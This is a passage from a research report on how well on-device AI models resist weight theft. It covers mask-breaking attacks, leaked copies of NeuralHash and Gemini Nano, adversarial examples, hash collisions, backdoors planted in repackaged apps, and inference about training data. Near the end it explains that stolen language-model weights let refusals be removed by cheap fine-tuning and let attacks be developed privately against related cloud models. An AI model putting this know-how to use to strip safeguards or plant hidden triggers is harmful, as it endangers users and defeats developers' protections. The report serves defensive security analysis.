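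Second, it compares four aligned views to find the directions that the low-rank masks occupy. Only the masks changed between views, so the attacker can separate them from the weights and subtract them. Third, it matches the remaining columns to the public model by direction, as ArrowMatch does. It replaces the most anomalous weights, which the sparse mask has probably changed, with their public values. It then adjusts the columns' lengths and trains the result on at most 1% as much data as the original training used.

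Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models. ViT-Base sorted images into 100 categories. The other three did up to three tasks each, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Against the full formula, with all four masks at once, the surrogates had these average accuracies:

| Model | Weights | Black-box attack | Collapse | Unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 68.4% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
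| BERT-Base | 110 million | 55.8% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 490 million | 59.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 69.8% | 92.1% | 93.9% |

The individual schemes did no better. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and task, Collapse reached 90.6% against LoRO and TransLinkGuard, 90.5% against TSQP and 90.3% against ArrowCloak. Unprotected models averaged 91.1% and black-box surrogates 62.5%. Training directly on the disguised weights, without Collapse, gave only about 40%, so the masks did stop an attacker who didn't know how to undo them.

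In a check on BERT, Collapse lined up all the columns correctly, recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity and found over 99% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed, so the accuracy didn't come mainly from the final training.

### How far the result reaches

All the stolen models were fine-tuned from public ones, and the last stage of Collapse requires the public version. The thief gains only what the developer added, which in these tests was the difference between roughly 63% and 90% accuracy. If a company trains a model from scratch and never publishes a related one, the attacker has no public version to compare it with. Wang and colleagues suggest that light masks might still work in that case, but none of these three studies tested it. An attacker could still remove part of the disguise, because the first two stages of Collapse don't use the public model.

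The models were also small. The largest had 1.54 billion weights, while phones can now run models with 8 billion. Every task had a fixed list of answers, whereas small errors have more chances to build up when a model writes a long text. But the algebra gives no reason to expect a larger model to be safer, and Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests that a single shared mask becomes easier to find as layers get wider.

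Zhou and colleagues tested only the masking step of each scheme and left out, for example, the special training in TSQP. They also ran each main test only once, although the results were so consistent across models that chance is an unlikely explanation.

They also proposed a stronger mask. Each released column combines two originals, so its direction no longer matches either. The mask mixes the rows in a similar way and changes the input to compensate. The accuracy of Collapse's surrogates fell to 62.2% on average, about the same as with the black-box attack. But in one of the nine tests, the surrogate was still 1.31 times as accurate as the black-box one.

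In the researchers' prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the new mask and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's calculations took only about 5 milliseconds of the first total and 6 of the second. Masking, moving data and recovering the answers took the rest. The prototype was written in Python and probably overstates how long these steps need to take, but the timings show how a fast GPU can end up waiting for the TEE.

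The new mask has been tested only against an attack designed for the old ones, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it is secure in general. An attacker who knew about the mixing might search for pairs of public columns that add up to each released one, though the mixed rows would make this harder. ArrowCloak also reduced the best attack of its day almost to the black-box level, but it was broken about a year later. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and proposes a new one.

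For a developer who fine-tunes a public model, light masks are therefore useful mainly against casual copying. TEESlice has a sounder design because the weights outside its TEE contain nothing private. Its security still depends on the TEE and on the random numbers that hide data passing between the TEE and the GPU.

### SecureInfer

In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) chose which parts of a language model to protect by how much each would reveal to a thief. According to their table of components, the TEE holds the weights that process attention, the large layers that follow them, and any small sets of weights added in fine-tuning, while the GPU handles simple operations such as additions. But according to the paper's summary, the GPU does other matrix multiplications on encrypted data. The difference matters because a TEE that did all the large multiplications would do most of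 the computation.

They tested a cut-down version of the Llama 2 model with four layers, on a desktop PC with a powerful GPU:

| Where the model ran | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 57 milliseconds | 17.40 |
| SecureInfer | 123 milliseconds | 8.44 |
| TEE only | 564 milliseconds | 1.81 |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times as fast as the TEE alone and about half as fast as the GPU. The full Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers, so these speeds don't show how it would perform on a model that people use.

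The security test is less informative. Nayan and colleagues had an attacker ask the model questions and train a surrogate on the answers. SecureInfer slightly randomized its outputs, and the surrogate's text matched the original model's poorly. This measures protection against imitation, which a developer could get by randomizing any model's outputs. ArrowMatch and Collapse examine the data that passes through the GPU, but this attacker didn't, so the test provides little evidence about whether the split itself hides the weights.

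### Keeping some layers in the cloud

A developer can also keep part of the model on its own servers. The phone runs some layers, sends the intermediate result over the network, and receives the output of the remaining layers. The phone's owner can't extract the weights of those remaining layers from the phone because they were never stored on it. The developer can cut off a user by refusing to run the layers on its servers.

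Delay is the main drawback of splitting a language model between a phone and a server. The model has to finish one token before starting the next, so every token needs at least one round trip to the server. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the network adds 10 seconds to a 200-token answer. An ordinary cloud service needs only one request for the whole answer, because the server generates every token itself.

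The intermediate results are also much larger than the text. Llama-3-8B, for example, represents each token as 4,096 numbers. A 512-token prompt is a few kilobytes of text, but at 2 bytes per number it becomes about 4.2 MB, which takes 3.4 seconds to upload at 10 megabits per second.

The app also stops working when the phone loses its connection. Splitting the model this way reduces privacy too. The intermediate results sent to the server are hard for a person to read, but they contain much of the information in the prompt, and whoever runs the server may be able to reconstruct parts of it. A company that promises that data never leaves the phone couldn't use this kind of split.

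The choice of which layers to put on the phone still matters. Zhang and colleagues studied splits that use a TEE, but an attacker can read the same weights from the exposed layers whether the hidden ones are in a TEE or a data center. Their results therefore suggest that keeping only the last layer of a fine-tuned model in the cloud would protect very little.

The phone's owner can also see what the server receives and returns, and can use these pairs to train a replacement for the missing layers. If the server ran only a single layer that multiplies its input by W, the owner could recover all of W. In the small example, the input (1, 0) returns the first row of W and (0, 1) returns the second. A long series of layers is much harder to copy, so the developer should keep a large, continuous part of the model on the server and limit how many requests each account can make.

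Combining this with TEESlice's approach would put a public model on the phone and only the privately trained parts in the cloud, so the weights on the phone would not need protection. The private parts would have to be in one block, preferably at the end of the model. If they were spread between 32 layers, each token could need 32 trips to the server, which would take 1.6 seconds at 50 milliseconds per trip.

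For many apps, dividing requests between two models would be simpler than dividing one model's layers. A small model whose theft would do the developer little harm answers easy questions on the phone, even offline, and a more valuable model on the server handles the rest. The server receives the full text of the harder requests, but each needs only one round trip, and none of the valuable model's weights are on the phone.

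## Models copied from browsers and operating systems

Apple, Google and Microsoft control the operating systems and browsers that run their models, so they could use protections that ordinary app developers can't. Outsiders still copied Apple's NeuralHash in 2021 and Google's Gemini Nano in 2024 and ran them elsewhere. No public copy taken from a device is known for the language models that now come with iPhones, Windows PCs and Android phones.

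### NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse. The check used NeuralHash, a neural network that turns an image into a short code, called a hash, so that slightly different versions of one picture get the same code. Because the phone calculated the hash, it had to store the network's weights.

Apple had already shipped a version of NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, released in December 2020. A developer known as AsuharietYgvar found it there under disguised names. The developer converted the network to ONNX, an open format that many programs can run, and rebuilt the rest of the algorithm in Python. In the announcement, which iHorseHead reposted on the MacRumors forum, the developer identified the network as a MobileNetV3, a well-known design, and told readers they could now try NeuralHash even on Linux.

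The developer shared the conversion program but not the model. ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, lists the project at 14.6 kilobytes, much too small to include the weights. Leaving out the weights made little practical difference, because anyone with the right version of Apple's software already had them and needed only the program. The project was still public in May 2025.

The copy worked well enough for people to experiment with it. *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021) reports that in early tests the hash survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Michael Tsai's blog, 2021) say that within hours someone found two different images with the same hash.

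AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reported Apple's reply that the extracted version was out of date and would not be used. But the final version would also have had to run on customers' phones, where someone could have looked for it in the same way.

### Gemini Nano in 2024

Gemini Nano is a version of Google's Gemini language model small enough for phones and browsers. Google began building it into Chrome in 2024, and the weights leaked almost at once. On June 25, Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) mentioned an "unofficial dump" of weights taken from the browser. A week later, Willison's *Chrome Prompt Playground* (2024) described finding a model file of about 1.7 GB in his copy of Chrome Canary, the browser's earliest test version.

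At least two accounts, wave-on-discord (in *gemini-nano*) and oongaboongahacker (in *Gemini-Nano*), posted a 1.78 GB weight file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The oongaboongahacker copy was still available in March 2025, about nine months after it went up, so Google had either not asked for its removal or asked without success.

The thieves don't seem to have had to break any encryption. A description of one copy, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, identifies the format as TensorFlow Lite, which standard tools can read. It also explains how to run the file outside Chrome's built-in AI system with MediaPipe, Google's open-source framework. A separate software project, *Gemini Nano*, was meant to run the same weights.

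Gemini Nano came in two sizes at the time, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights. Browsertech Digest could not tell which one Chrome used. The file's size fits either 3.25 billion weights at a little over 4 bits each or 1.8 billion at about 8. In both cases, the leaked model was compressed, and Google presumably keeps a more precise version of the weights.

People have also posted some of Chrome's other models. By March 2025, dejanseo's public collection, *chrome_models*, held many of the smaller ones. In January 2026, another account, SanFengLee, uploaded *gemini-nano-from-chrome*, labeled as Gemini Nano from Chrome, but the label doesn't establish which files the upload contained. The clearest public copies of Gemini Nano are still the ones from 2024.

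### How Chrome delivers the model

Chrome doesn't include Gemini Nano in its installer. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser fetches it:

1. A website or extension calls one of Chrome's AI functions for the first time.
2. Chrome measures the speed of the computer's graphics processor. It then chooses a larger model, with about 4 billion weights, or a smaller one, with about 2 billion. Some computers without a suitable graphics processor can run the model on the main processor, and the weakest get no model at all.
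3. Chrome downloads the model in the background. The download continues if the user closes the tab, and resumes if they close the browser and reopen it within 30 days.
4. If the function needs add-on weights, Chrome downloads those too.

These add-ons use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Like LoRO's masks, they add the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights, but they do this to specialize the model, not to hide it. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) explains that this lets many features share one large model, each with its own small add-on.

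Apple calls such add-ons adapters. Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024) describes an adapter as effectively a list of differences from the original weights. Someone who copies only an adapter therefore can't use it without the right version of the base model.

Chrome checks for a new base model whenever the browser starts and for new LoRA weights every day. It downloads each new base model in full, because the weights can change so much between versions that sending only the differences would be slow. Each new base model also needs new LoRA weights. Chrome deletes the model if the disk is nearly full, if an employer's policy disables it, or if the computer has gone 30 days without meeting the conditions for using it.

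None of this does much to keep the weights secret. Every update gives each eligible user a complete copy of the latest weights, and deletion removes only the copy that Chrome manages. LiteRT-LM, the program that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome, is open source, and Google has offered developers direct access to it since September 2025.

Google keeps one part of the system closed. Linux distributors build browsers from Chromium, Chrome's public source code. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, these browsers lack a Google component and never download the model. But anyone with a suitable computer can install the official Chrome.

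### The 2026 dispute over Chrome's file

By the spring of 2026, Chrome was placing a model file of about 4 GB on ordinary users' computers. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff drew attention to this in May in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. He had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac on April 23 for an automated test that visited websites without any keyboard or mouse input. The Mac's log of file changes showed that Chrome installed the model the next day, in under 15 minutes.

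One possible explanation, based on Google's documentation, is that if scam detection is on in a new profile, a website can sometimes trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available.

Hanff argued that storing the file without consent broke the European Union's ePrivacy Directive and its data protection law, the GDPR. Another complaint was that Chrome downloaded the file again after users deleted it. The legal claims were Hanff's professional opinion, not a court's finding, but others confirmed the basic facts. In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, the reporter described finding the file on their own Mac and agreed that Chrome had not asked first.

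Many users got little benefit from the model, despite the disk space it used. In *Inside Chrome's / Edge's silent 4GB AI install*, Gariépy examined a standard Windows installation of Chrome 147 and found that only one of 12 listed features, scam detection, had ever used the model, and it had last run in July 2025. The prominent "AI Mode" button in the address bar sends queries to Google's servers instead of using the local model.

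Google responded that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model supported scam detection and tools for developers without sending users' data to the cloud. According to the statement in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), the company had in February begun adding a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads. Two days later, Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reported that many users still didn't have the setting.

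Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation with important answers to on-device AI* that Google rewrote its help page in August. The page now says the download needs about 20 GB of free space. Kerns (2026) adds in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that the installed models still take up only about 4 GB. Google's page for developers, *The Prompt API*, lists a minimum of 22 GB of free space.

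The dispute was about users' control of their own computers, and hardly anyone discussed whether the weights were secret. News sites told readers where to find the file so that they could delete it. Anyone who can find and delete the file can also copy it, and asking permission before the download wouldn't prevent that.

### Is Chrome's model already public?

A copy of Gemini Nano is worth less if most of its weights are already public. Google publishes the open-weight Gemma models, and in April 2026 it described Gemma 4 as the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Gemini Nano 4 has two versions for Android phones, a fast one derived from Gemma 4 E2B and a more capable one derived from Gemma 4 E4B.

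The 4 GB file in the May dispute was older than Gemma 4. Gariépy found the model listed on Chrome's diagnostic page as "v3Nano", with a version number dated June 30, 2025, nine months before Google announced Gemma 4. It may still have been related to an earlier Gemma model. A comment in source code hosted by Flutter, Google's app-development project, calls Chrome's Gemini Nano a "Gemma-based model", but this passing description doesn't identify which Gemma model or how much Google changed it.

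Chrome may be moving to Gemma 4. In June, PiunikaWeb (2026) found an experimental setting in Chrome Canary for running the browser's AI functions on Gemma 4, but could not confirm that the setting switched the model. This is evidence of a test, but it doesn't show that the model has changed for ordinary Chrome users.

The model description for litert-community's *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm* says that supported Android phones provide Gemma 4 "as Gemini Nano", and the same page offers the E2B weights as a 2.59 GB download. A thief who extracted Gemini Nano 4 from a phone would gain only what Google had added to those weights, such as further training and LoRA weights for particular features.

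### Apple Intelligence

Apple gave app developers a working copy of one of its system models. In 2025, it introduced a framework that lets apps use the language model behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features (Apple, 2025). *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) explains that developers could also train their own LoRA adapters for this model. They needed a model to train on, so Apple offered a toolkit with "model assets" matching a specific version of the system model.

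*Training Custom Adapters* includes a test in which the toolkit generates text in ordinary Python, so the assets are enough to run a model outside Apple's apps. Apple relied on a contract to control them. In *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer told the developer scwl to accept the latest license agreement before trying the download again. Developers needed further permission to release an app with a custom adapter, but not to train one.

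Apple authorized this distribution, so it doesn't count as extraction, but it meant that someone who wanted to study the weights could sign up as a developer instead of attacking an iPhone. Apple has since ended the program. In a June 2026 forum thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, it told a developer that it would no longer support adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. People who downloaded the old toolkit still have their copies.

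Apple's newer models include one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* explains that the larger one stays in the device's flash storage and each prompt activates only some of its weights. Apple designed this to save memory, but it might also slow a thief, because someone who copied the contents of memory during one prompt would probably get only part of the model.

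It is harder to judge how well Apple protects the stored files. According to Securing, Apple encrypts app developers' Core ML models with AES-128, a strong, standard cipher, but it may protect its own system models differently. NeuralHash was a system model, and its disguised names were not enough to protect it.

### Windows and Edge

Phi Silica, Microsoft's main language model for Windows, runs on the NPU of Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft says it runs entirely on the device. Windows Update installs new versions automatically. No public copy of its weights is known. Attackers also have less reason to steal it than a wholly private model, because Microsoft developed it from a version of Phi-3.5-mini, which is open-weight.

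Microsoft's Edge browser stores its model much as Chrome does. On a Windows PC, Gariépy found Phi-4-mini in an ordinary user folder, as about 2.4 GB of ONNX files. Phi-4-mini is an open-weight model, so hiding those files would protect little. Gariépy also found a 168 MB image model for detecting scam pages. Secrecy may matter more for that model, since a scammer with a copy could test pages against it in private.

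### Gemini Nano on Android

On Android phones, Gemini Nano runs in a system service called AICore. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes how AICore holds the model and its LoRA weights, receives requests from apps and returns the answers. Another system component, Private Compute Services, handles the downloads. An app's package therefore contains no model for an auditor or thief to find, and the app can't simply open the service's files.

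The software company Luciq reports that Gemini Nano doesn't work on rooted phones and that AICore limits how many requests an app can make at once and per day. The request limits would slow down anyone trying to train a surrogate model on Gemini Nano's answers. Refusing to run on rooted phones also stops the simplest way of reading another program's files, though an attacker may be able to hide that a phone is rooted.

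Outsiders have learned about these models without getting any weights. RESONEO's *Reverse Engineering & Prospective* (2026) decrypted 274 manifests (files describing a software package's contents) from an experimental version of the AICore app and found code names and a long list of possible features. DEJAN's *What does Gemini think about your brand?* reconstructed the approximate instructions Chrome gives Gemini Nano to check a page for scams. A competitor might learn about Google's plans from such findings, but couldn't run the model with them.

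Android's protection may also depend on what Google does in Chrome. 9to5Google reports that the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones use a model called "nano-v3", and Chrome's diagnostic page listed "v3Nano". The similar names don't prove the weights are the same, and Google may have compressed them differently for phones. If the weights are the same, someone could get the phone model from a desktop browser. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with apps that hid their models on iPhones but left readable copies on Android.

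### What a missing copy shows

The platforms differ both in how they store weights and in what outsiders have made public:

| Model | How users receive the weights | What is public | Has a copy run elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | Inside iOS, under disguised names | A tool for converting the user's own copy | Yes |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome, 2024 | A readable file | Copies of the 1.78 GB file | Yes |
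| Gemini Nano in Chrome, 2026 | A file of about 4 GB in an ordinary folder | Its location, and an upload with unclear contents | Not shown |
| Apple Intelligence, 2025 | Inside the operating system, and in Apple's toolkit | No known copy taken from a device | Yes, using the toolkit |
| Phi Silica | Through Windows Update | No known copy | Not shown |
| Phi-4-mini in Edge | Ordinary files in a user folder | The original open-weight model | Yes, the original |
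| Gemini Nano on Android | Inside a system service | Code names and features | Not shown |

The absence of a public copy is weak evidence that a model is well protected. NeuralHash was on iPhones for about eight months before anyone published a way to extract it. Apple's protection had not weakened, but its announcement gave people a reason to look, and one developer found a way to extract the model in less than two weeks.

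People posted Chrome's weights within weeks of the first tests, when getting them took little more than copying a file. Gemini Nano on Android has been a well-known target for longer, so someone would probably have posted its weights by now if they were equally easy to copy. The lack of a public copy most likely means that getting them takes real skill, at least for someone with ordinary tools.

However, a thief who wants to use a model privately has no reason to publish it, so the public record can't rule out such thefts. Many potential attackers would also find it easier to download Gemma 4 or Phi-4-mini for free. A developer whose model has no public substitute should expect attackers to try harder, and should find little reassurance in the fact that nobody has published Phi Silica.

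## What an attacker can do with a copied model

How much protection a model needs depends on what a thief could do with its weights that they couldn't do by querying it, and on how much harm that would cause. Tricking an app into mistaking a rose for a tulip does little damage, but tricking a bank's face check may let an attacker empty an account.

### Fooling the model

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a model get it wrong. To create one, an attacker must find the changes that affect the answer most. Suppose a model multiplies three pixel values by 2, −3 and 1, adds up the results and accepts the image if the total is above zero. An attacker who can see those weights and wants the image rejected knows to lower the first and third pixels and raise the second. Changing each by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, the largest drop possible with changes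 of that size.

Real networks are more complicated, but their weights allow a similar calculation. It produces the gradient, a list of how quickly the model's error rises as each input number increases. If x is the image, L is the error and ε is the largest change allowed to any number, the simplest attack is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Without them, an attacker who tested one color value at a time would need 150,528 queries for a 224-by-224-pixel color image. Practical black-box attacks use fewer queries by testing random combinations of changes, but they get only a rough estimate of the gradient.

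Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, searched 62,583 real apps, found 245 different models and attacked them with six white-box and three black-box methods. Each test used 50 images per category and changed no color value by more than 16 steps out of 255. A model counted as defeated if one method fooled it on at least 80% of the images.

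Without adaptation, the attacks defeated only 16 models, or 6.5%. An attacker also has to know how the app prepares an image and what each output number means. The researchers built a program that works this out from the app's code, and with it the attacks defeated 116 models, or 47%. A weight file is therefore much more useful to an attacker who also has the app.

The attacks defeated 103 of the 204 models that the researchers could load outside the app, compared with 13 of the 41 that they could only query. The two groups contained different models, so the gap only roughly measures how much having the weights helps an attacker. Generating the adversarial examples took an average of 2.7 minutes per model with white-box methods and 62 minutes with black-box methods.

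Deng and colleagues thought it impossible to turn a TensorFlow Lite model back into one that allows gradient calculations. Two years later, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, did this for 226 of 244 models from Android apps. They then tested nine image classifiers, comparing attacks built on the converted copy with attacks built on a similar public model that they had trained for the same task:

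| Size of the change to the image | Images fooled, using the copy | Images fooled, using the similar model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% to 90% | 0% to 5% |
| 0.1 | 15% to 96% | 0.2% to 20% |
| 1.0 | 96% to 100% | 2% to 41% |

The copy gave the attacker a large advantage, but the smallest changes worked much better on some classifiers than others. The 89% success rate highlighted in the paper's summary is for changes of that size on one object recognizer. On four of the other classifiers, the rate was below 3%.

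An attacker can sometimes use a similar public model instead of a copy of the target model. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found public models similar to those in ten Android apps and used them to attack all ten successfully. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, developed this approach further for models that developers had adapted from public ones. Hiding the weights of such a model therefore removes only part of the risk.

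The damage also depends on what the model does. Deng and colleagues judged that 20% to 30% of the models they studied did security-critical work, such as recognizing faces or identity cards. One app with about a million downloads used a model to read traffic lights from a car's dashboard camera. The researchers had only black-box access to it, so they trained a surrogate model using 50,000 queries. Eight of the ten adversarial images they made with the surrogate fooled the original model. A TEE would not have prevented this unless the app had also limited queries.

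Developers can make models harder to fool by training them on adversarial examples. Deng and colleagues tested this on 20 models and found that it made 37.5% of the examples ineffective, on average, and took less than three hours per model. However, an attacker who copies the retrained weights can use them to make new adversarial examples.

These results only partly carry over to language models. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can. The gradient can suggest which words to replace, but the attacker then has to test each replacement. The attacker often has a different aim too, such as getting the model to follow hidden instructions or answer a question it should refuse. Language models that accept images may be easier to attack, because pixels allow small adjustments. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues attacked a language model, so their success rates don't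 apply to one.

### Colliding images in NeuralHash

An attacker who copies a model that compares images can work out how to alter an image to change the model's output. For example, NeuralHash, Apple's network for recognizing known abuse images, turns an image into 128 numbers and combines them in 96 different ways. Each positive result becomes a 1 and each negative result a 0, giving a 96-bit hash. Someone with the weights can calculate which pixel changes will flip a particular bit.

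Someone created the first collision, a pair of unrelated images with the same hash, within hours of the conversion tool's release. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then tested how reliably an attacker could do this. They computed target hashes from 20,580 pictures of dogs, then altered each of 10,000 other images to match the nearest target. They succeeded with 90.8% of them. Some of the altered images had visible patches of color, but many looked almost unchanged.

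An attacker could use collisions to frame someone by sending them harmless images whose hashes match those of illegal images. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* calls this attack forgery and distinguishes it from evasion, in which someone alters an illegal image so that its hash no longer matches.

According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple replied that the copied version wasn't the final one and that its servers would make further checks. Apple (2021) had described these checks in a security review. An account needed about 30 matches before Apple could see anything, a second hash function then checked the matches, and human reviewers looked at whatever remained.

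The point about the final version was weak, and the cryptographer Matthew Green expected that version to have collisions too. The further checks protect better against forgery. The second hash function runs only on Apple's servers, so an attacker can't calculate its gradient. According to press reports collected on Michael Tsai's blog, an attacker would also need to know hashes from the secret database and get more than 30 colliding images onto the victim's phone.

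The second check works only if images that collide in NeuralHash rarely collide in the other function. Apple has not published the evidence needed to judge this. In a small test, Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition tools, ran colliding images through a different network, CLIP, which distinguished them. Roboflow did not test Apple's second function, but its result supports the idea of a second check.

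None of this stops evasion, because an altered image that doesn't match NeuralHash never reaches the second check. But people could also avoid the scan by turning off photo uploads to Apple's cloud, so a copied model was of little extra help to them.

NeuralHash also has collisions that nobody created on purpose. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran it on 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces. They found 12 collisions, the first after about 70,000 images, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash should need about 280 trillion images to produce one. A set of photos without people produced none. A newer version, found on Macs since early 2024, gave very similar results, and Apple reproduced the findings.

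Finding these collisions requires only the ability to run the function, so hiding the weights in a TEE would not prevent it. But the test compared every face with every other, about 20 billion pairs, and found 12 collisions, or roughly one in 1.7 billion. Apple planned to compare photos with a fixed list, so the test doesn't show how many innocent photos its system would have flagged.

Apple dropped the plan, so it never had to rely on its answer. The company confirmed the decision in December 2022, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed.

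### Altered apps and hidden triggers

An attacker can also change a copied model, put it back into the app and persuade people to install the altered app. Users would soon notice a simple change that made the model fail all the time, but a backdoor is harder to spot because the model works normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

*DeepPayload* (2021) added a small trigger detector to existing models and tried to put the altered models back into 116 Android apps. Of these, 54 ran without crashing. The only effective protection the researchers found was software that stops a rebuilt app from working. Deng and colleagues found just three cases in which an app checked that nobody had changed its model.

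The attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* leaves the model's structure unchanged. The researchers converted the app's model back into a trainable form, then trained it on a mixture of ordinary images and images with faint triggers. A separate network made a different trigger for each image, so defenders had no single mark to look for. The researchers did not need the developer's training data, because they could infer from the model's category labels what kinds of images to collect.

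Researchers tested 11 models from real apps, including ones for recognizing banknotes, traffic signs and pneumonia. On average, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 96.4% of the time. Average accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, from 91.2% to 91.1%, but the pneumonia model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. Of the 89 models the researchers extracted, these 11 were the only ones whose purpose and categories they could fully identify, so the attack may be harder on other models.

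The tests show that an attacker can alter the models, but give little indication of how many people would install apps containing the altered versions. *You Shall not Repackage! Demystifying Anti-Repackaging on Android* (2020) cites a 2012 finding that 86% of Android malware was in rebuilt apps, and a 2014 finding that attackers had copied 77% of the top 50 free Google Play apps into other stores. Those figures are old, but they suggest that people install such copies. A rebuilt app has a different digital signature from the genuine one, so Android won't accept it as an update, and the attacker usually needs the victim to install it separately.

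Keeping the weights secret does little to solve this problem directly. The app needs to check the model's digital signature before loading it and keep the file where other apps can't change it. This protects people who have the genuine app, but an attacker who rebuilds the app can try to remove the check. To protect people who install rebuilt copies, the developer depends on app stores to find and remove them.

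### Learning about the training data

Training leaves traces of the data in the weights, and an attacker can look for them in two main ways. First, the attacker can test whether a particular record was in the training data, because a model often makes smaller errors on examples it was trained on. The second way, called model inversion, uses the gradient to construct an input that would produce a given output. For a face-recognition model, that input might resemble a person's face.

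An attacker may learn more from a fine-tuned model by comparing it with the public original. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a public language model on its letters. If the new model assigns a sentence a probability thousands of times higher than the original does, the letters probably contained that sentence or many like it. Either could reveal something private, but only an exact match identifies a particular letter.

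The risk that a copied model will expose private data depends on what it was trained on. Apple says it did not train NeuralHash on abuse images, so the model's weights can't reveal any. A model trained on public photos can expose little private information, while one trained on medical records or customers' messages may expose a lot. Zhou and colleagues note that their converted models could support inversion attacks, but they did not measure how much such attacks would reveal.

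Before releasing a model, the owner can measure how much it reveals about its training records. One test compares the model's errors on those records with its errors on similar records left out of training. If the errors differ clearly, the owner should remove sensitive records and train again. That protects the people in those records even if someone copies the weights.

### Attacking a larger relative

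A small model copied from a phone could help someone attack the developer's larger models in the cloud. If both were trained on similar data, or the small one was trained on the large one's answers, they may make similar mistakes. The attacker could then develop an attack in private on the small model and use only the finished version on the cloud model.

For this use, the small model is related to the target but not a copy of it, so the better guide in Zhou and colleagues' tests is the similar public model. Attacks made with that model fooled the target on 2% to 41% of images with the largest changes. Deng and colleagues also attacked 41 models that they could only query, and attacks transferred from another model defeated seven. They found that examples made on full-precision models transferred poorly to compressed ones. Phone models are usually compressed, but an attacker going from phone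 to cloud would be transferring examples in the opposite direction.

All of this evidence comes from image models, and none of it compares a phone model with a larger one from the same developer. The evidence makes the threat plausible, but it doesn't show how often an attack developed on Gemini Nano, for example, would work on Google's cloud models. Those models are also much larger and may have separate filters, which the attacker can't study on the phone.

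Even a low success rate could be useful to an attacker who can try many times. If each attack had a 5% chance of working and the chances were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attacks would succeed. In practice, similar attacks tend to fail together, and a cloud provider can notice an account that keeps failing.

A developer can measure how much releasing a small model would help attackers against its large one, because it has both. It can create attacks on the small model, try them on the large one and compare the results with those of attacks created on public models. Only the extra successes count as harm from releasing the small model. There may be hardly any if the small model is close to one the developer has already published, as Gemini Nano 4 is to Gemma 4.

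### Removing refusals

Gekker and colleagues noted that anyone with a language model's weights can remove its refusals with fairly little fine-tuning. LoRA add-ons reduce the computing resources this takes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-8 add-on has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with nearly 17 million in the layer itself.

The thief also escapes every safeguard that isn't built into the weights. A cloud service can filter requests and answers, keep records and close accounts, but it can do none of this when the model runs on the thief's own computer.

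How much harm a stolen model adds depends on what it can do that public models can't. The owner should compare it with the best open-weight model of any size, because a thief with a desktop computer can run models too large for a phone. A general model with 2 to 4 billion weights will probably add little, but a small model that a company has trained on unusual data, such as confidential laboratory results, could add much more.

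The owner should make this comparison after removing the refusals from its own model, because a test of the normal version would measure only how often it refuses. If the version without refusals would cause serious harm, the owner should consider not shipping the model.

### Commercial reuse

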